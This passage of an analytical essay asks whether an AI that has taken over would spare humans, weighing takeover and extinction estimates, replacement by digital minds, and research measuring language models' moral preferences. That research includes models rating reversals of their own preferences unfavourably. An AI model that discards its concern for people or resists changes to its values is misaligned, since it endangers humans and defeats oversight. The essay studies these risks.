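In the earlier price-per-principle model, the theorist gives up weak judgments to get a simple theory, because simple theories explain more. An AI does not need its preferences to explain anything, so it would need another reason to simplify them.

An AI might simplify its values for a few reasons. When it designs a successor, it may find it easier to check that the successor shares its values if there are fewer of them. Several AIs may find it easier to reach an agreement if each has a single aim. An AI might also have learned to prefer elegant values from the writings of people who prefer them.

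If an AI's concern for humans has a weight of one millionth, and meeting their needs takes a billionth of its resources, sparing them is worth nearly a millionth of everything to the AI. By its present standards, removing the concern would be worthwhile only if having simpler values increased its success at its main goal by about one part in a million. On Greenblatt's figures, a year's delay loses less than a billionth of the available resources, so simpler values would have to save the AI the equivalent of at least a thousand years, which seems a lot to gain by deleting one preference.

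The margin is much smaller for weaker concerns. At a weight of two billionths, with the same needs, a simplification that saved about one billionth would be enough to override the concern, and slightly easier negotiation with another AI might save that much. The AI could also keep the preference but never act on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are bad at pursuing very small priorities that take few resources and are unlike everything else they do. He also thinks that AIs competing in an industrial race might be unable to spare humans if any AI that did so lost a substantial fraction of its resources. The concern would then fail to protect humans, even if no AI had decided that it was mistaken.

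### Caring about the wrong thing

Giving more weight to the AI's concern can make matters worse if that concern is for something that only resembles us. Suppose the AI wants happy human-like minds to exist and has set aside enough resources to support the eight billion people now alive, but the same resources could instead run eight trillion digital minds with equally happy lives.

| What the concern counts | Keep existing humans | Replace them with digital minds |
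|---|---|---|
| Happy human-like minds | 8 billion | 8 trillion |
| Existing humans who fare well by their own lights | 8 billion | 0 |

The first kind of concern favours replacement by a thousand to one, and giving it more weight only strengthens the AI's reasons to use our atoms. This is another case of replaceability. The conclusion is close to Shiller's, but without his reluctance to force the change on existing people. If the AI also gave existing humans a bonus, they would survive only if each counted for more than a thousand digital minds. An AI with this concern would also reject a compromise like Bostrom's preserve.

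Habryka expected something like this. He thought an AI that cared about human-like beings would have an ideal of them that current humans do not meet. He speculated that for a system trained on text, the ideal might be a mind better than ours at producing internet text. Another participant in the discussion bet that beings an AI had optimized in this way would still be people in the ways he cared about. Even if that is true, it would not help anyone the AI had replaced.

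An AI that prefers such replacements does not have a weak concern for humans as defined earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that few of the concerns an AI might have would meet this definition, and that many more would nearly meet it. Christiano answers that it is fairly natural for a mind to care about respecting what someone actually wants, and that an AI doesn't need a perfect theory of people's preferences to ask them whether they want to be killed.

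### Niceness that does not maximize

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why this kind of respect might behave differently from a small term in a sum. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he observes that Yudkowsky's best-known example, an AI that turns everything into paperclips, closely resembles a total utilitarian. Both aim to fill the universe with a favoured pattern, and the atoms in existing people could almost always be better used to make more of it.

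Carlsmith thinks that being nice to someone means giving weight to what that person wants. In an interview, Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by extremely slow aliens whose society he disliked. They agreed that Fridman would not simply slaughter the aliens to escape. Carlsmith's explanation is that the aliens do not want to die, and that this is in itself a reason not to kill them. Such a reason concerns particular individuals, so creating a thousand happier aliens would not make up for killing the ones who wanted to live.

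He connects this with the liberal idea of boundaries. If a group of people obeyed the law, treated others well and spent all their money on paperclips, which they kept in their gardens, most of us would think this odd, but we would not take their gardens away just because we could make better use of them. In the 2023 discussion, Vladimir Nesov similarly suggested that the simplest form of concern for others is to leave them and their surroundings alone. This partly answers Soares's worry about wishes that go wrong, since an AI that was unsure how to help us could leave us alone.

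If an AI treats not killing people as a limit on how it may pursue its goals, a larger number of digital minds can't outweigh that limit, and the AI will give up *k* to spare humans whatever the value of *e*. Humans would still have very little say in what happened to the rest of the universe. Carlsmith would regard a future of almost nothing but paperclips as a catastrophic waste, though a very different kind of wrong from killing everyone.

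Carlsmith does not predict that AIs will be nice in this sense. He grants that Yudkowsky may be right that niceness depends on contingent facts about humans, and he doesn't claim that many other kinds of agents would arrive at it. A limit on action is also the sort of commitment Kagan attacked, and an AI persuaded by his argument might abandon its own. But most moderates have read arguments like Kagan's and kept theirs, so an AI that reasoned as they do would keep its own too.

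### The best case on each side

Those who expect an AI to override its concern for humans can argue that reflection is only one of several dangers to that concern, so they need not claim that the AI would reason like Singer or Smart. The concern must be for existing people rather than something that resembles them. It must make the AI willing to give up a share of its resources, however large the total, since a fixed amount would become negligible. It must also survive changes in the AI's concepts, the design of successors and competition with other AIs. If there were five such tests and the concern had a 70 percent chance of passing each, it would have about a 17 percent chance of passing them all. The bullet-biters add to the pessimism because they show that people who reflect with great care can come to accept killing someone if it produces more good in total.

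The opposing case starts from how little an AI would lose by sparing humans, perhaps less than a billionth of what it wanted. In the cases of Parfit's smaller population, Singer's donor and Smart's sheriff, either choice involves a large sacrifice, so a theorist who protects the intuition has to give up something substantial. Hardly any of the philosophers who bit bullets could have kept the intuition by giving up as little as the AI would. Even Smart gave no sign that he would have framed the innocent man to save someone a minute's work. We should expect only a mind that strictly maximizes a single quantity to refuse so small a loss, and a mind can be coherent without doing that.

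The five tests are also not independent. An AI that cares about people because they object to dying is likely to pass several of them together, since its concern is already for existing individuals and does not depend on how many galaxies there are. Someone who thinks such a concern is likely could therefore reasonably give a probability much higher than 17 percent.

Greenblatt thinks there is an 85 percent chance that AIs which had taken over would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, and a 20 percent chance that such a motivation would not be enough. Together these give about a 70 percent chance that the AIs would have the motivation and it would be enough. The 85 percent includes motives other than concern, such as the hope of trading with aliens who would want humans alive. After a takeover, he still puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 percent and expects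 about half of all people to die, partly because an AI might kill many of them to win.

The reader who proposed the example about stars put about a 1 percent chance on an AI caring about humans because of its training, and 10 to 15 percent on its caring for any reason. He argued that if developers could give an AI the right kind of concern, they could probably have prevented the takeover. John Clark Levin, in a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He doubts that humans would passively die as a side effect of industrial growth because, he argues, they would fight back. These numbers aren't based on measurements, and experiments on current models can test only some of the assumptions behind them.

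Humans might also survive even if the AI had no concern for them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) assumes that a superintelligent AI would ignore human interests, and argues that catastrophe is not guaranteed even if the AI is also vastly more powerful than humans. It considers AIs that humans can punish, AIs that compete with each other for what humans produce, and a single AI without rivals. A weak concern for humans would matter most in the worst case it examines, a powerful AI with no long-term stake in humanity's future.

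Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to end up with a strange desire to alter or kill humans, partly because on reflection it would probably endorse something less specific than a preference about the particular people now alive. A preference for sparing those people is just as specific, so reflection could remove it too. His best reply is that a general respect for what existing agents want would protect humans without being specifically about them.

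## How language models handle conflicts between principle and intuition

Nobody can yet test how a superintelligent AI would treat its own weak concern for humans, but researchers can ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to make moral choices. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text, then train them further to give helpful and harmless answers. A model's answers about moral choices can show whether its preferences are consistent and whether reasoning changes them, but they are weaker evidence of how it would act.

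### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from "You receive a kayak" to "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each question offered two of these, and the model was told to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options.

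They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices. It gives each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1, so the model should choose the first outcome about 84 percent of the time. If the fitted function also predicts choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, the preferences are fairly coherent.

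The predictions became more accurate as models got larger. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1 percent. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

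*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found similar coherence in seven newer models: GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-Plus. The fitted utilities predicted, on average, 94.4 percent of the held-out answers for choices about religions, animals, countries and policies.

Models are less consistent about amounts than about rankings. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. Someone who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should be indifferent between keeping the first and trading it for the second plus $10. The researchers concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the models' answers. These were judgments about someone else's preferences, and a model might be more consistent about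 its own.

A model could become more coherent in this sense without systematizing its values, and still keep hundreds of isolated concerns. The function that Mazeika and colleagues fitted has a separate average for each of the 500 outcomes, so it could fit perfectly even if no general principle connected them. The trend also comes from comparing different models, so it does not show that any one model would make its preferences more coherent by reflecting on them.

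Another result suggests that a model might prefer to keep its concerns. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to evaluate futures in which one of their own preferences had reversed. Larger models rated reversals of their strongest preferences less favourably than smaller models did. The researchers say this does not show that present models resist attempts to change them. The models rated small reversals less negatively, so they might have only a slight preference for keeping a concern for humans as weak as the one in the last section.

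### Trades between lives

To compare the value that models put on different lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people saved and fitted a curve for each group:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the number of people. Suppose *a* is 1 for both Americans and Japanese people, while *b* is 2.3 higher for Japanese people. Saving one Japanese person then has the same utility as saving ten Americans, because ln 10 is about 2.3. The researchers report roughly this exchange rate for GPT-4o, and a similar rate of ten Christian lives for one atheist's.

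*Utility Engineering* adds that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people if someone asks it directly. If so, its general principle conflicts with its judgments about cases. Its utility curve also conflicts with the total view, because saving a hundred people instead of ten adds only as much utility as saving ten instead of one, though it saves ten times as many additional people.

The exchange rates depend heavily on the wording. A critic reran the published code after rewording each option to also specify who would die. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from about 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives for one atheist life to 1.4. Because of the logarithm, a modest change in the gap in *b* can change the rate this much. With *a* at 1, reducing the gap from 1.8 to 0.5 is enough to produce the drop in the American–Japanese rate.

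The critic suspected that the models had instead been answering which piece of news would be more welcome. The paper's lead author replied that the prompts did ask models to compare the states of the world that each piece of news implied. But a model could then prefer one piece of news because of what it suggests about a country's hospitals, without valuing that country's people more.

When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) let GPT-4o say it was indifferent, in *Randomness, Not Representation*, it valued lives equally across countries. Mazeika and colleagues had tried to account for indifference by averaging over both orders of the options, so a model that always answered "A" would count as undecided. Averaging removes a bias towards the first option, but not a slight tendency to choose a particular country when the model is forced to choose.

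Mazeika and colleagues ran their own checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by translating the questions into six other languages, introducing typing errors, relabelling the options and placing the questions inside long software tasks. The utilities remained highly correlated. This is compatible with the critic's results, because two sets of utilities can rank outcomes in much the same order and still imply very different exchange rates.

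The researchers also concluded that GPT-4o is selfish, because it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. In a smaller test, the critic found that GPT-4o-mini valued benefits to "you" much less when the prompt specified that "you" meant an AI assistant. The model may not have taken "you" to mean an AI without that addition, so the conclusion that GPT-4o is selfish is doubtful.

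The model sacrifices nothing by giving any of these answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* then used its fitted rankings in experiments on behaviour, and its title reports a gap between the rankings and the behaviour. A model may therefore rank outcomes very consistently without working any harder for those it ranks highest.

### Following rules or counting lives

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with people. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The first study used 22 realistic dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas where self-interest conflicted with the common good. When an act would have done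 more good but broken a moral rule, the models usually recommended doing nothing. People also tend to prefer inaction, but less strongly.

Some of the models' apparent loyalty to rules against causing harm may be a habit of saying no. In a second study, with 490 participants, Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however they phrased the question. Suppose a doctor asks whether to switch off a patient's ventilator, and the model says no. If she asks instead whether to leave it on, following the same answer would kill the patient. People showed no such bias, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

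In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues studied how models justify their choices. They wrote 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can save only one of two groups. The groups had one to five members and differed in age, gender, fitness or social status. The models included GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek V3, and versions of Claude and Gemini.

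The researchers sometimes told a model to reason step by step before choosing, and sometimes told it to choose first and explain afterwards. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into sixteen types, half consequentialist and half deontological (based on duties and rules). In the table, a score of 1 for lives means a model always saved the larger group, and 0 means it never did. The balance of reasons runs from −1, when all are deontological, to 1, when all are consequentialist.

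| What the model did | Score for lives | Balance of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Chose, then explained | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Reasoned, then chose | 0.79 | 0.05 |

Models that reasoned before answering chose to save more lives, although they gave fewer consequentialist reasons. These findings are compatible because the researchers classified appeals to equality as deontological, and models that made such appeals more often also tended to save the larger group. The premise that everyone matters equally, which utilitarians share, implies that five criminals count for more than one doctor.

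Samway and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on associations from its training, such as how people write about doctors and criminals, when it has to choose without reasoning first. On that account, reasoning helps a general principle override a case judgment. But a model can save the larger group in these dilemmas without biting a bullet. Few people would find that choice hard to accept, because nobody has to kill a healthy patient for his organs.

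The researchers also compared six reasoning models, which developers train to deliberate before answering, with similar ordinary models. The reasoning models scored 0.13 higher for lives on average. The largest increase was from 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.87 for a version trained on the output of DeepSeek R1. R1 scored only 0.02 higher than DeepSeek V3. Five of the six reasoning models also gave more consequentialist reasons than their counterparts.

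Like deliberation, training a model to produce answers people prefer can raise its score for lives. Samway and colleagues examined four models before and after this training. The score rose in all four, although three gave fewer consequentialist reasons afterwards. Developers who are only trying to make a model's answers more popular may therefore also make it more willing to count lives.

The reasons a model gives for a choice may not be its real ones. Reasons models gave before choosing predicted their choices better than the explanations they gave afterwards, so the later explanations look more like rationalization. Samway and colleagues warn that even reasoning written before an answer may not show how the model reached it.

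### Discussion among copies of a model

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. Each model first rated alone, on a scale from 1 to 7, how acceptable harmful acts were. Two or three copies of the same model then discussed each dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgment. Each copy then reflected privately and gave a final rating.

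Discussing dilemmas in groups made the models more willing to accept direct harm, such as pushing one person off a footbridge to save five. The odds of a higher acceptability rating were about 1.8 times those for a model working alone. Every model moved in this direction, although GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. Discussion did not significantly change ratings of indirect harm, such as diverting a trolley. It therefore weakened the intuition that leads most philosophers to judge pushing the person differently from diverting the trolley.

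A utilitarian who would push the man usually reasons from the principle that everyone's good counts equally. Keshmirian and colleagues used a questionnaire that measures this impartial concern separately from willingness to use harm as a means. The table shows how much discussion in pairs or larger groups changed agreement, in the units of their statistical model. Positive numbers mean agreement increased.

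| Model | Harm as a means | Impartial concern |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 3.35 | No clear change |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.67 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.63 | −5.36 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.43 | No clear change |
| Qwen3 | No clear change | No clear change |
| QwQ | 2.61 | −0.77 |

Five models became more willing to use harm as a means, while none became clearly more impartial. The paper's text nevertheless reports an overall increase in impartial concern, which is hard to reconcile with these results. If the results for individual models are right, most of the models weren't following a utilitarian principle to its conclusion, because they became more accepting of harm without adopting more of the impartial concern that is supposed to justify it.

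That would be worrying for a different reason than Smart's verdict on the sheriff, which he accepted reluctantly and for the sake of hundreds of lives. The models relaxed a prohibition after talking to copies of themselves, which gave them no new facts. The instruction to reach a shared judgment may have encouraged them to agree with whichever copy argued most confidently for acting. Instructing some copies to defend the prohibition could test this.

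### Showing a model its own contradiction

*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) looks for contradictions in models' moral answers by translating them into formal logic. In one example, a model praises a decision that gives people equal access to library resources, but also says that a utilitarian could justify funding the busiest branches. These answers need not conflict, because someone can describe a utilitarian's view without sharing it. A fair test would have to show that the model endorses the principle it describes.

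*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares models' stated preferences with those their choices reveal when the wording and context change. A mismatch would show that a model's principle and its judgments conflict, but not which it would give up. People in Schoenegger and Grodeck's experiment had to make that choice, and more often revoked the principle. Mazeika, Samway, Keshmirian and their colleagues did not require any model to choose between the two.

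Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could ask a model whether we should always do whatever saves the most lives, and then describe the surgeon's case. If the answers conflicted, the researcher could ask which of them, if either, the model would change. The researcher would also need to reverse the order of the questions and phrase each in several ways, because a tendency to answer "no" could otherwise be mistaken for a conviction about killing.

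There is less direct evidence on whether reflection changes a model's concern for humans. *Utility Engineering*'s lead author said in his reply to the critic that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates between lives much closer to one to one. This would be another case in which reasoning moved models from uneven judgments towards a principle of equality. It would not show whether a model had come to care more about people or less, since it could value everyone equally but very little.

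A better test would be to ask a model, before and after long reflection, how much of some other goal it would give up to keep existing people alive. The test should include an offer to replace those people with happier digital minds, to separate concern for existing humans from concern for happiness. But training rewards models for sounding considerate, so the answers might show only what the model had learned to say. Researchers would also have to give the model tasks in which protecting people made it less successful at its main goal.

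### What developers ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, including being "honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". On ethics, it favours something close to reflective equilibrium, without committing to any one theory. If Claude's reasoning reaches a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share, Claude should take this as a strong sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, even if it cannot find the mistake.

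Many of Singer's critics also rejected his arguments because the conclusions seemed wrong to them. This reply has a well-known weakness, because many people once rejected arguments against slavery for the same reason. Under Claude's constitution, Claude may reach unusual conclusions when it discusses ethics but should act in conventional ways, which reduces the risk. Hare and Singer recommended a similar division, though they thought the unconventional conclusions were true.

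Anthropic's constitution for Claude does not always follow common intuitions. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic asks for much higher standards of honesty than many people accept, citing white lies about unwanted gifts as something people usually allow. This is closer to Kant's view than to ordinary opinion. Thezvi welcomes the strictness but doubts that a mixture of everyone's intuitions will be enough when the stakes are high, since both ethicists and ordinary people can get things very wrong.

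OpenAI describes its comparable document, the Model Spec, as "primarily intended for human readers" (quoted in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*), while Anthropic says its constitution puts precision ahead of accessibility. Anthropic's choice makes sense if the main reader is a model in training, but it leaves the public less able to judge which moral views the company is teaching.

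Anthropic says that it uses the constitution at several stages of training, that Claude uses it to produce training data, and that publishing it helps people tell which behaviour Anthropic intended. That is a good reason to compare the document with measurements. However, the measurements above can't yet settle how well the training works, because Mazeika and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, and Cheung and colleagues tested Claude models released before the 2026 constitution. To find out whether the guidance makes a difference, researchers would have to give newer models persuasive arguments for harming people and see both what the models conclude and what they do.
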